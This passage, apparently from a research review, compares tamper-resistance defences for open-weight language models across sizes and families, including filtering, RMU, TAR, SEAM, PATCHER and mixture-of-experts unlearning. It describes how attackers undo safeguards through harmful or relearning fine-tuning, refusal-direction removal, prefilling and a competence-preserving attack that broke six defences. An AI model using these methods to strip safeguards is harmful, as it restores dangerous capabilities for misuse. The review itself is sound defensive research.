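One possible reason is again the filtering underneath RMU, which would stop it from falling far below document filtering at any size. Another possible reason is that Rathi and Radford kept the same RMU settings at all six sizes, including the constant that sets how far RMU pushes the model's activations. Glarou and Jaggi point out that activations differ in scale from model to model, so the same constant can affect some models much more strongly than others. Glarou and Jaggi tied the constant to each model's typical activations and searched for the other settings again at every size. The resulting weight on preserving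 the model's behaviour on ordinary text was 125 for the smallest model and 1 for the largest.

If tuning is the main reason, RMU's steep decline across the first series of model sizes partly reflects settings that suited small models better. These two papers don't show whether tuning is the main reason, but retuning RMU at each size on unfiltered models would settle the question.

Both papers rank token removal above document filtering, but they also disagree about how much better it is. From Rathi and Radford's figures, undoing token removal took almost 9 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi found that it took about twice as many at 1.03 billion. The difference in size may explain some of this. But Glarou and Jaggi also used a stricter document filter, which caught 99% of the medical documents in a test set. Their filter would have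 missed 15% if they had set its threshold as Rathi and Radford did, at the point that best balanced missed documents against false alarms. A document filter that misses more documents makes token removal look better by comparison.

### What an attacker has recovered at parity

In both relearning tests, the attack ends when the defended model predicts PubMed text as well as the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi tested the models' medical knowledge at that point by measuring how unlikely the correct answers to medical questions were under each model. Lower scores are better. The figures are for the 521-million-parameter models and are relative to the unfiltered model.

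| Defence | Before the attack | At parity on PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The document-filtered model was slightly worse at medical questions after the attack than before it, even though it had caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed text. This is probably because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages and had little practice with journal articles. Three training steps on PubMed can teach a model how journal articles read, and that may be enough to match the unfiltered model's score on PubMed text.

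This weakens both ladders as evidence about dangerous knowledge. The low recovery figure of 0.1 million tokens is only the number of tokens needed to match a score on one kind of text. The attack did improve the RMU model's performance on medical questions, from very bad to about as bad as the filtered model's. That fits the idea that RMU puts a thin layer of suppression over what the model already knew.

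DETER's lead also depends on how long the attack lasts. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models well past parity, up to 16 million tokens at 1.03 billion parameters. On medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout, but token filtering had caught up with it by the end, and did so sooner on the larger model. By the PubMed measure, DETER takes more than 9 times as much training to undo as token filtering at that size, but ranking the two by medical knowledge after a long attack would give a tie.

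### Experiments at a single size

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. They targeted proxies for biological weapons knowledge instead of medical knowledge. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, which made up 8.4% of the main pretraining data. One version of the filter removed all of them. In another version, for the last stage of training, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless.

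They then fine-tuned each model on biothreat-related papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) and tested it on questions from WMDP's biosecurity section. They had removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as those defended with circuit breaking, which *TamperTest* lists as representation rerouting. The filtered models were also the most resistant to every tampering attack except a latent perturbation scored with multiple-choice questions.

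The 305 million tokens for plain filtering at 6.9 billion parameters can't be compared directly with the 2.09 million for DETER at 1.03 billion, because the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi's own filtered model gave way after 0.10 million tokens, and a sevenfold increase in size can't plausibly make the same kind of defence 3,000 times stronger. O'Brien and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens in advance and tested how many questions the model could answer along the way. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to reach a fixed target for predicting text, which a model can reach while still failing medical questions. The attacks also differed, since O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, while Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest one on each model.

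*Deep Ignorance* therefore adds a ranking at one larger size, in which filtering ranks above a defence applied after training, but it doesn't add a model size to either series.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) present Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text that a classifier labels as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved part, which the developer sets to zero before release. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, and measured how much biology text an attacker needed to restore the model's biology performance to the level of an unfiltered model.

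Undoing RMU took 13 million tokens. Undoing a filter that removed only biology articles took 85 million, and undoing SGTM or a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science took 92 million each. RMU was also easier to undo than filtering in Rathi and Radford's series of models. These token counts are roughly 75 times as high as Glarou and Jaggi's for RMU and 700 times or more for filtering, though the models were nearly the same size. Each step of this attack used 260,000 tokens of biology text, more than twice what Glarou and Jaggi needed in total to undo document filtering at 224 million parameters.

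Shilov and colleagues trained models with 8 to 64 million parameters and measured leakage, which is how much the rest of the network learns from unwanted text that the classifier missed. They didn't measure relearning across these sizes. They trained bilingual models on children's stories and tried to remove the Spanish. One model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved part of the network was removed, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the leakage was 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew. That is encouraging, since knowledge that never leaks can't be uncovered later, but it doesn't show whether relearning gets slower or faster with size.

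### A ladder to 5 billion parameters

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the largest size in this section. Their method, GRAM, is related to SGTM. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. Text on that subject always updates the matching module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. Deleting the module removes most of what the model learned about the subject. Across the seven sizes, they compared GRAM with data filtering and with a filtered model that learned the sensitive subjects through a detachable LoRA correction.

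In the relearning test, the attacker trained models of every size on about 0.5 million tokens of virology text. Each defence was then scored by how early in training an unfiltered model had been as good at virology as the attacked model. By this measure, all three defences held up better on larger models, and GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size.

The improvement with size is less impressive than it sounds, because the attacker had the same amount of text at every size while the models and their training data grew. At 50 million parameters, the unfiltered model trained on about 2.5 million tokens of virology, and the attacker had a fifth as much. At 5 billion parameters, it trained on about 250 million, and the attacker had 0.2% as much. An attacker with relatively less text should recover relatively less, even if the larger model is no harder to tamper with. In a post also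 called *Modular pretraining enables access control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects the defence was meant to remove.

The comparison across model sizes also provides little evidence about rankings, because the three defences performed so similarly that they can hardly be ranked. MaxEnt, the one unlearning method that Roland and colleagues tested, did much worse, and fine-tuning brought the unlearned model back to nearly the level of the unfiltered one. But they tested MaxEnt only at 800 million parameters.

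### How far the results reach

The most consistent finding is that keeping knowledge out during pretraining resists tampering better than removing it afterwards. Four teams, using different data, attacks and scores, found this in comparisons with RMU at 254 million and 1.8 billion parameters, MaxEnt at 800 million and circuit breaking at 6.9 billion. Glarou and Jaggi tested it more directly at 521 million parameters by applying DETER's gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining instead of during it, with an added term to protect ordinary knowledge. The result was only 1.06 times as hard to undo as filtering alone, compared with 13.53 times for DETER.

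Tests on small models should be enough to establish a broad ranking like this, because the gaps are large. Choices between methods with closer results are less certain, and researchers already depend on them. Glarou and Jaggi chose gradient ascent over six other suppression methods in tests at 113 million parameters, checked the best of them at 224 million, and used gradient ascent for all larger models. Their experiments couldn't have shown whether another method would overtake it at a billion parameters.

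They did find that the best schedule can change with size. Starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining gave the most resistance at all three sizes they tested. However, starting at the beginning did less damage to biology, and this advantage nearly doubled from 113 to 521 million parameters. A developer who cares about both resistance and biology might choose a late start for the small model and an early one for the large model.

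Extending the curves to larger sizes is riskier still. If we again assume that recovery cost grows as a power of model size, the exponent for DETER's cost in tokens was about 0.3 between the first two sizes, 1.4 between the next two and 0.4 between the last two. Extrapolating from 1.03 billion to 8 billion parameters, an eightfold increase, gives a cost of about 4 million tokens with the lowest exponent and about 40 million with the highest. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2,700 times as many parameters as the largest model on that ladder, and it is a mixture-of-experts model, while every model on these ladders is dense.

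Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might become more effective as models grow, but only up to a point, and then become less effective, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that slip past the filter or from a few examples in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could already use biothreat information when the prompt contained it. Experiments that stop at 1.8 billion parameters can't rule out a reversal in larger models, and Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion.

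## Refusal defences repeated on several model families and sizes

Testing refusal defences on several models takes much less compute than testing data filtering, because refusal defences need no new pretraining. Four papers from 2026 each apply a set of defences to at least three models and attack all the models in the same way. The defended models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the papers are better evidence about families than about size.

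### Seven defences on three models

Hossain and colleagues run nine attacks on every model in TamperBench. Six are malicious fine-tuning: full and low-rank harmful fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning in French, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning. Two are benign fine-tuning, full and low-rank, and one is a latent perturbation. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a search program tries 40 combinations of settings, with up to 1,024 training steps, to find the highest StrongREJECT score. Hossain and colleagues then discard trials that exceed their 10% limit on MMLU-Pro losses and keep the most harmful of the rest. They use a single fixed setting for the latent perturbation because one run takes seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run.

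The protocol's main strength is that it runs a separate search on each model, because a fixed attack that happened to suit Llama better than Qwen would make the two families look different even if they weren't.

The 10% rule works less well. The search optimises only for harmfulness, and the rule applies only afterwards, so if a defended model easily loses capability, few of the 40 trials may pass and the attacker has in effect searched less. The MMLU-Pro scores are also noisy because they come from only 560 questions. The rule allows a model that starts at 45% to fall by 4.5 percentage points, about twice the standard error of a single score, but a model that starts at 8% can fall by only 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error.

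Hossain and colleagues applied the seven defences they rebuilt to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, producing 21 defended models. T-Vaccine, which perturbs selected layers during safety training, and CTRL both cut MMLU-Pro scores on the two Llama models from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Even so, average harmfulness under malicious attack stayed at 0.70 or more.

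Four other defences had almost no effect: SDD; Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less; CRL, which pushes the internal representations of harmful prompts together; and RSN-Tune, which retrains the neurons most active on harmful prompts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, all four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

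Like Qwen, Llama-3-8B got no benefit from TAR, even though it is the base model from which Meta made Llama-3-8B-Instruct and has the same size, design and pretraining. The difference within the Llama family is as large as the difference between families, so these results don't show that TAR works on Llama but not on Qwen. A gap of 0.06 is also small when every defence has failed.

Because several of these defences were meant for weaker attackers, Hossain and colleagues added a weakened low-rank attack with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. On each of the three models, they retuned Booster and a simplified TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. They then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model. Tuning Booster lowered harmfulness after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuning the simplified TAR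 lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength low-rank attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences.

The gap between 0.07 and 0.41 is the best evidence in TamperBench that the same defence can really be stronger on one model than on another, because Booster had a separate hyperparameter search on each. The gap may not be due to model family, though, because Qwen3-8B has been through its developer's post-training and Llama-3-8B hasn't. The search also used only 30 trials to set 12 hyperparameters, so it may have missed Booster's best settings for Llama-3-8B.

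### The attacker that each defence assumes

*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for failures like these. It surveys 15 defences and finds that they all rely on one of two strategies. Anchoring defences, such as TAR, Booster and RepNoise, try to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective, so that the model keeps refusing as the attacker trains it. Self-destruction defences, such as SDD, let the attacker make the model compliant but cause its general ability to collapse in the process.

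Many defences in both groups simulate the attacker during training. In simplified form, they minimise

L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

L_align is the ordinary loss for a safe and useful model, θ′ is the model after a simulated attack, and R penalises behaviour the defender doesn't want from the attacked model. R is high for an anchoring defence if the attacked model complies with harmful requests, and for a self-destruction defence if it is still good at ordinary tasks.

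The weak point is SimAttack, which represents one particular attacker with a fixed number of steps and a fixed goal. In all these defences, that goal is to lower the model's loss on harmful answers. Defences that don't simulate an attack assume the same goal in other ways, for example by flattening the loss around the released weights so that harmful training has little gradient to follow. But real attackers also need the model to stay competent, because otherwise its harmful answers are worthless. An attacker who pursues both goals moves the weights along a different path, and the defence has shaped only the area around the path it was designed for.

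To test this, Zloczower and colleagues wrote a single attack designed for both goals and used it unchanged on six defences. A run on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters takes about an hour on one GPU. Harmfulness rose every time, and average scores on four general benchmarks mostly moved by less than 0.03. A second attack, designed only to raise harmfulness and using an unusual training schedule, broke SDD on all three models they tried, which supports their view that the protection is local. They also conjecture that an attacker can unlock any capability that a defence hides but doesn't remove, and the six broken defences are good evidence for this but not proof.

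The argument matters for rankings as well as security. If a defence mainly stops the attack its developers had in mind, its rank depends partly on how closely the tester's attack resembles that one. The resemblance could also vary between models, since the same training steps change some models more than others.

### Five defences in order on three models

Zloczower and colleagues attacked each defended model with three random seeds and measured the share of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier judged harmful. The table gives the average rise in that share after the attack. Vaccine, which T-Vaccine refines, perturbs every layer during safety training. CTRAP is a self-destruction defence. VAA gives extra training to the safety examples that models forget most easily.

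| Defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 0.200 | 0.416 | 0.307 |
| CTRAP | 0.229 | 0.375 | 0.324 |
| Vaccine | 0.701 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| SDD | 0.705 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| VAA | 0.707 | 0.705 | 0.239 |

The sixth defence, Unlearn-Smooth, was available only as one released checkpoint, so it can't be compared across models. Its rise was 0.738. The attack also raised its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 48 percentage points, so the released model must have performed poorly before the attack.

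The five defences form ten pairs, and seven of these pairs rank in the same order on both Llama models. The ranking on Qwen3-8B matches Llama 2's on six pairs and Llama 3.1's on five. Unrelated rankings would match on five pairs on average. At first sight, the order transfers moderately well within a family and hardly at all between families.

Most of the disagreement, however, is between defences with very similar results. Vaccine, SDD and VAA are within 0.015 of one another on both Llama models, and Booster and CTRAP are within about 0.04 of each other on every model. Without these close pairs, six pairs remain, and their order is the same on both Llama models, with Booster and CTRAP each rising less than Vaccine, SDD and VAA. Four of the six have the same order on Qwen3-8B, and both exceptions involve VAA, which moves from last or nearly last to first.

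On Qwen3-8B, VAA leads Booster and CTRAP on the average rise in harmfulness but falls behind both on the worst run, which matters most for security. Its average rise was 0.239, with a standard deviation of 0.285 over three seeds, so at least one run must have raised harmfulness by 0.40 or more. The runs against Booster and CTRAP varied so little that none can have raised it by as much as 0.38. With VAA ranked below both on Qwen3-8B, all six pairs of defences have the same order on all three models.

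VAA may also have damaged Qwen3-8B before the attack. The attack raised the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 13 percentage points, which suggests that the defence had lowered it. A damaged model may be harder to fine-tune for any purpose, which could explain why some runs failed.

A more serious problem is that the rise in harmfulness depends on how harmful the model was at the start. A defended model that goes from 0.05 to 0.75 rises by 0.70, while one that goes from 0.55 to 0.75 rises by only 0.20, although both end up equally harmful. Zloczower and colleagues' tables don't give the starting levels, so Booster's small rise on Llama 2 could mean that the defence held up well or that the model was already giving many harmful answers. The results do agree across models, but they may not reflect tamper resistance.

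### From 1 to 8 billion parameters

Kuo and colleagues have the most useful results on model size. They trained two defences, TAR and SEAM, on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. SEAM is a self-destruction defence. It pushes apart the directions in which training on harmful answers and training on ordinary answers would move the weights, so an attacker who makes the model more harmful should also make it worse at everything else.

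The main attack removed the refusal direction. The table gives the attack's success rate, as a percentage, on harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of unsafe questions and answers.

| Parameters | Undefended | SEAM | TAR | Reduction from SEAM | Reduction from TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 68 | 38 | 16 | 30 | 52 |
| 3 billion | 59 | 41 | 22 | 18 | 37 |
| 8 billion | 85 | 73 | 26 | 12 | 59 |

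TAR ranks first, SEAM second and no defence last at all three model sizes. Three rankings of three items would match by chance one time in 36, so this is stronger evidence than a match between only two. SEAM's advantage shrinks with size, however. It prevents 30 successes in every 100 prompts at 1 billion parameters but only 12 at 8 billion, so a developer who tested it only on the smallest model would greatly overestimate its effect on the largest.

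The decline is less regular under other attacks. When Kuo and colleagues combined removal of the refusal direction with response prefilling, SEAM's advantage over the undefended model was 19 points at 1 billion parameters, 9 at 3 billion and 13 at 8 billion. With prefilling alone, which is a weak attack on these models, SEAM did slightly better than TAR at 8 billion (6% versus 9%).

TAR's protection weakened as model size increased on AdvBench and HarmBench, although it looked stable on BeaverTails. On AdvBench, removing the refusal direction succeeded against TAR 9% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 22% at 3 billion and 68% at 8 billion. On HarmBench, the figures were 16%, 34% and 77%. SEAM did worse than TAR on both sets at every size, so the ranking held again.

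Some of this growth comes from how Kuo and colleagues counted successes. They tried the attack at every layer with three strengths, and counted a prompt as broken if any version worked. Larger models have more layers, so the attacker had 48 tries at 1 billion parameters and 96 at 8 billion. When the attacker had 20 random tries at every size, success against TAR on AdvBench still rose from 4% to 52%, so the extra tries explain little of the growth.

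A more likely explanation is that TAR was in effect a weaker defence on the larger models. Kuo and colleagues used ROUGE-L to measure the word overlap between the models' answers to harmless instructions and reference answers. TAR lowered the score by 6.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 3.7 at 3 billion and 2.7 at 8 billion. They also used between 4 and 16 simulated attack steps, whereas TAR's developers had used 64. They chose these numbers to balance refusals of harmless requests against compliance with harmful ones. If TAR disturbed the large model less, that could explain why it also protected it less. Separating the effect of model size from the strength of the defence would require tuning TAR to do the same damage at every size, then comparing how well it resisted tampering.

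The attack success rates also differ between the paper's tables. Removing the refusal direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM succeeds on BeaverTails 38% of the time in one table, 23% in another and 43% in a third. With TAR at 8 billion parameters, the HarmBench rate is 33% in one table and 77% in another. Changing the judge affects the results at least as much. With a different judge and different BeaverTails prompts, the attack on the 8-billion-parameter models succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 98% with SEAM and 83% with TAR. The order is the same as before, but SEAM's advantage over no defence falls from 12 points to 1, and TAR's from 59 to 16.

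### Three families at the same size

Kuo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The figures are again percentage success rates on BeaverTails.

| Family | Defence | Refusal direction removed | Prefilling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 68 | 30 | 80 |
| Llama | SEAM | 23 | 17 | 75 |
| Llama | TAR | 16 | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen | none | 70 | 27 | 68 |
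| Qwen | SEAM | 16 | 34 | 63 |
| Qwen | TAR | 26 | 2 | 30 |
| Gemma | none | 93 | 20 | 96 |
| Gemma | SEAM | 80 | 16 | 76 |
| Gemma | TAR | 76 | 4 | 66 |

TAR beats SEAM in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is removal of the refusal direction on Qwen, where SEAM leads by 10 points. A researcher who ran only that attack would have reported that the ranking flips between families. But SEAM's result on the small Llama varied by 20 points between tables, twice this lead. SEAM also did worse than no defence on Qwen under prefilling, 34% to 27%. If each defence is judged by the attack that works best against it, which is the one an attacker would use, TAR is first, SEAM second and no defence last in all three families.

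TAR is a better defence than SEAM on all three families, but how much it helps varies. Against the best of the three attacks, it lowers the success rate by 64 points on Llama, 40 on Qwen and 20 on Gemma. On Gemma the attacker still succeeds on three prompts in four, and TAR's lead over SEAM is only 4 points, so a Gemma developer could learn almost nothing from that ranking about whether the model was safe to release.

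### PATCHER, and TAR in last place

TAR does far worse in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a defence called PATCHER. Like TAR, PATCHER simulates attacks during training, but it uses each simulated attack many times. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 steps it trains the original model to minimise

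α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts and α is 0.5. The model therefore learns to refuse both as it is and with the attack's changes added to its weights. The procedure then simulates a fresh attack, and it repeats the cycle 15 times.

The PATCHER paper compares its method with Vaccine, Booster, TAR and plain refusal training on three models. The attack was 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded after the attack, averaged over AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests.

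| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATCHER | 20.9 | 28.2 | 46.0 |
| Plain refusal training | 51.1 | 54.4 | 76.8 |
| Booster | 54.9 | 53.4 | 76.8 |
| Vaccine | 64.3 | 60.4 | 80.8 |
| TAR | 88.1 | 88.1 | 73.9 |

PATCHER ranks first on all three models, and its lead over plain refusal training stays between 26 and 31 points. But attacks against it succeed more than twice as often on the largest model (46%) as on the smallest (21%), so its level of protection doesn't transfer. Plain refusal training and Booster are too close to separate on any of the models, and both stay ahead of Vaccine.

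TAR is the only method whose rank clearly changes, from last by a wide margin on both Qwen models to second on Llama-3-8B. This isn't good evidence of a family or size effect, because the Qwen and Llama results come from different implementations of TAR. PATCHER's developers trained TAR themselves for the Qwen models, but they ran out of memory on Llama-3-8B and used the checkpoint that TAR's developers had released.

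The Qwen version of TAR may also never have learned to refuse reliably, which would explain why it did so much worse than plain refusal training. PATCHER's developers ran TAR for 250 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps, or 16,000 steps, to roughly match the 15,000 steps used for plain refusal training, Vaccine and Booster. But TAR updates the defended model only once per round, so its model received 250 updates while the others received 15,000. It also started without any refusal training, as all the Qwen models did, whereas TAR's developers start with a model that already has a safeguard.

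Here too, the size of PATCHER's lead depends on which model judges the answers. The main results use Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, but PATCHER's developers also had four other models regrade Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers for every method except TAR. All five judges ranked the remaining methods in the same order: PATCHER, plain refusal training, Booster, Vaccine. PATCHER leads plain refusal training by 30 points with Qwen3-Max but by only 3 to 6 with the other judges, which is little more than the variation between runs.

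PATCHER has also undergone less adversarial testing than the older defences. Its developers tried a range of stronger attacks on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a low-rank attack with a higher learning rate raised the attack success rate above 60%. They suggest simulating a wider range of attackers during training. If Zloczower and colleagues are right, that would help against the simulated attackers but leave the model vulnerable to others.

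### Re-implementation and untuned settings

TAR's rank varies across these comparisons. When any defence does well on one model and badly on another, the cause may be the model, the version of the defence or the settings.

Hossain and colleagues tested two versions of TAR on the same base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so we can estimate how much the version matters. The version they rebuilt had an average harmfulness of 0.79 after malicious attacks. The checkpoint released by TAR's developers still refused 38% of harmful requests after those attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Since refusals score zero, the checkpoint's average can't have been higher than 0.62. The two versions therefore differ by at least 0.17. This is nearly three times the 0.06 difference between the rebuilt TAR's effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its effect on Qwen3-8B, where it had none.

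The released version's resistance also came with a much larger loss of capability. It scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the score was still only 24% when a language model graded the answers by meaning. TAR can evidently produce anything from a strong defence that badly damages the model's capabilities to a weak defence, depending on who trains it and how.

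Hossain and colleagues checked each defence they rebuilt, which is more than most comparisons do, but several of the checks were on models outside the main test. They did check TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it lowered average harmfulness only from 0.760 to 0.717. Booster and T-Vaccine worked as expected on the older Llama-2-7B. CTRL reduced harmfulness on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.58 to 0.37. RSN-Tune showed no benefit, either in the rebuilt version or in its developers' own code. If a defence works on Llama 2 but fails on Llama 3, the defence may not transfer, its settings may not transfer, or the second attack may have been stronger.

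Settings can also make a defence's side effects appear to differ between model families. CTRL, which rewrites training data, sharply lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores. But when Hossain and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same kinds of data without the rewriting, its score fell even further, to 3%. The drop therefore came from the choice of data or the training settings, which someone could fix without changing the defence.

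The ranking of Booster and Vaccine differs across three papers. PATCHER's developers found that Booster did better than Vaccine on all three of their models, and Zloczower and colleagues found that harmfulness rose less with Booster on all three of theirs. Kuo and colleagues found the reverse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Zloczower and colleagues used. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 56.8% of the time against Vaccine and 71.8% against Booster. Kuo and colleagues took their fine-tuning attack from the paper that introduced Vaccine, so Vaccine's better result is what we would expect if defences do best against the attacks their developers had in mind.

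The order of Booster and Vaccine changed between two tests of the same base model, but neither paper that tested them on several models found a change between families. For this pair, the tester's choices affected the ranking more than the model did.

Only Hossain and colleagues report tuning a defence's settings separately for each model, and only for Booster and the simplified TAR. After tuning, Booster's result still differed between Qwen3-8B (0.07) and Llama-3-8B (0.41), but only under an attack with 64 steps and 2% harmful data. The full-strength attack erased the difference. The PATCHER paper describes a search for good Vaccine and Booster settings but reports a single choice for each. It argues that Booster, Vaccine and TAR need careful retuning for every model size and that PATCHER doesn't. If so, part of PATCHER's lead on the larger models may come from poorly tuned rivals.

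## Unlearning methods compared on dense and mixture-of-experts models

The studies of refusal defences and pretraining methods covered so far used dense models, but the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Unlearning, unlike filtering, needs no new pretraining run, so researchers can feasibly test the same methods on several mixture-of-experts models.

### Why routing matters

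A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the largest block of a dense layer with many smaller sub-networks, or experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, the router scores each expert with r(x) = W_r·x and keeps the K experts with the highest scores. The layer then outputs

y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights g_i(x) come from the router's scores. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 such layers with 256 experts each. It sends each token to 8 of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

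Routing complicates unlearning in mixture-of-experts models. Most unlearning methods minimise a forgetting loss on hazardous text plus a weight α times a retention loss on ordinary text. Both losses act on the same parameters in a dense model, but a mixture-of-experts router may send hazardous text to one set of experts and ordinary text largely to another. The forgetting loss then changes some experts strongly while the retention loss has little effect on them. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports this mismatch in models from the DeepSeek and Qwen series and argues that no single α can fully correct it.

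Unlearning can also change which experts the router picks. *GRIP* (2026) measures this change with routing stability, which is the number of experts picked both before and after unlearning divided by the number picked at either time. If unlearning replaces two of a token's eight experts, six stay the same and ten appear at least once, so routing stability is 0.6. *SEUF* (2024), an early study of the problem, found that existing methods worked less well on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones. It attributed this to routing changes, which spread the damage to experts that had little to do with the target knowledge.

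Changing the router might also hide knowledge without removing it. If the router stopped selecting the experts that store virology knowledge, the model would fail virology questions even though those experts were intact. An attacker would only need to restore the original routing to recover the knowledge.

### Scores before any tampering

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, ran nine unlearning methods on three mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and Intern-S2, a model for scientific work. In the biology tests, five methods avoided collapse on all three models. (A method collapsed if it cost the model more than half its original score on any of four general benchmarks.)

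RMU was one of the five methods. Gradient difference (GD) raises the model's prediction error on hazardous text while lowering it on ordinary text. PDU makes the model's predictions on hazardous text more uniform while limiting its error on ordinary text. NPO makes hazardous text less likely than it was under the original model, with a loss that levels off as the text becomes unlikely. SimNPO works similarly but without using the original model.

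The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions straight after unlearning. Lower is better, and guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 83.2 (85.8) | 83.4 (87.1) | 78.9 (71.4) |
| GD | 81.0 (74.7) | 66.9 (85.1) | 28.6 (40.5) |
| PDU | 47.8 (67.7) | 54.8 (87.1) | 69.4 (68.5) |
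| RMU | 44.1 (84.7) | 37.4 (86.1) | 29.2 (68.4) |
| NPO | 76.4 (83.6) | 76.9 (82.2) | 65.0 (57.1) |
| SimNPO | 76.4 (82.6) | 74.6 (81.5) | 64.3 (58.5) |

PDU leads GD by 33 points on Qwen3.5 and by 12 on Intern-S2, but trails it by 41 on Gemma 4. These gaps are far too large to be noise. Across all five methods, only three of nine pairs rank in the same order on Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, excluding NPO and SimNPO, which tie on Qwen3.5.

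The swap may come more from the settings than from the models. Jin and colleagues searched for good settings, but in biology they used GD with the same learning rate and the same α on all three models. These settings barely changed Qwen3.5, but on Gemma 4 they removed nearly all the measurable biology knowledge and more than two-fifths of the maths score. In the cybersecurity tests, with a learning rate five times as high, GD reduced GSM8K to 0.4% or less on all three models. GD evidently has a narrow range between having no effect and ruining the model, and a shared learning rate will fall in different parts of that range on different models.

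PDU can also be effective on Gemma 4. On the cybersecurity questions it had the lowest score of any method there, 25.1%, and it left GSM8K at 69.8%. Its poor biology result came with almost no loss of general knowledge, so a stronger setting might have removed more biology knowledge.

RMU is the most consistent of the five methods, ranking first or second on every model. On Qwen3.5, it nearly halved biology accuracy and left the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, unchanged at 82.4%. So at least one method designed for dense models can suppress knowledge in a mixture-of-experts model without the general damage that *SEUF* described. But Jin and colleagues tested no dense models for comparison, so their results don't show whether RMU would have done better on one.

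### After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning

All of those scores were measured before any tampering. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, after removing the life-science material. This benign fine-tuning used one learning rate and one random seed, so it is a milder test than an attack that trains on biology data and searches for the best settings.

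They also tested their own method, REX, which adds eight new experts to every layer and is meant to move the hazardous knowledge into them. The new experts start as copies of the existing experts that the router favours most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. During training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, ordinary text updates only the original ones, and two extra loss terms train the router to keep the two kinds of text separate. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge. Biology accuracy fell to 32.4% on Qwen3.5, 29.6% on Intern-S2 and 33.6% on Gemma 4.

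| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
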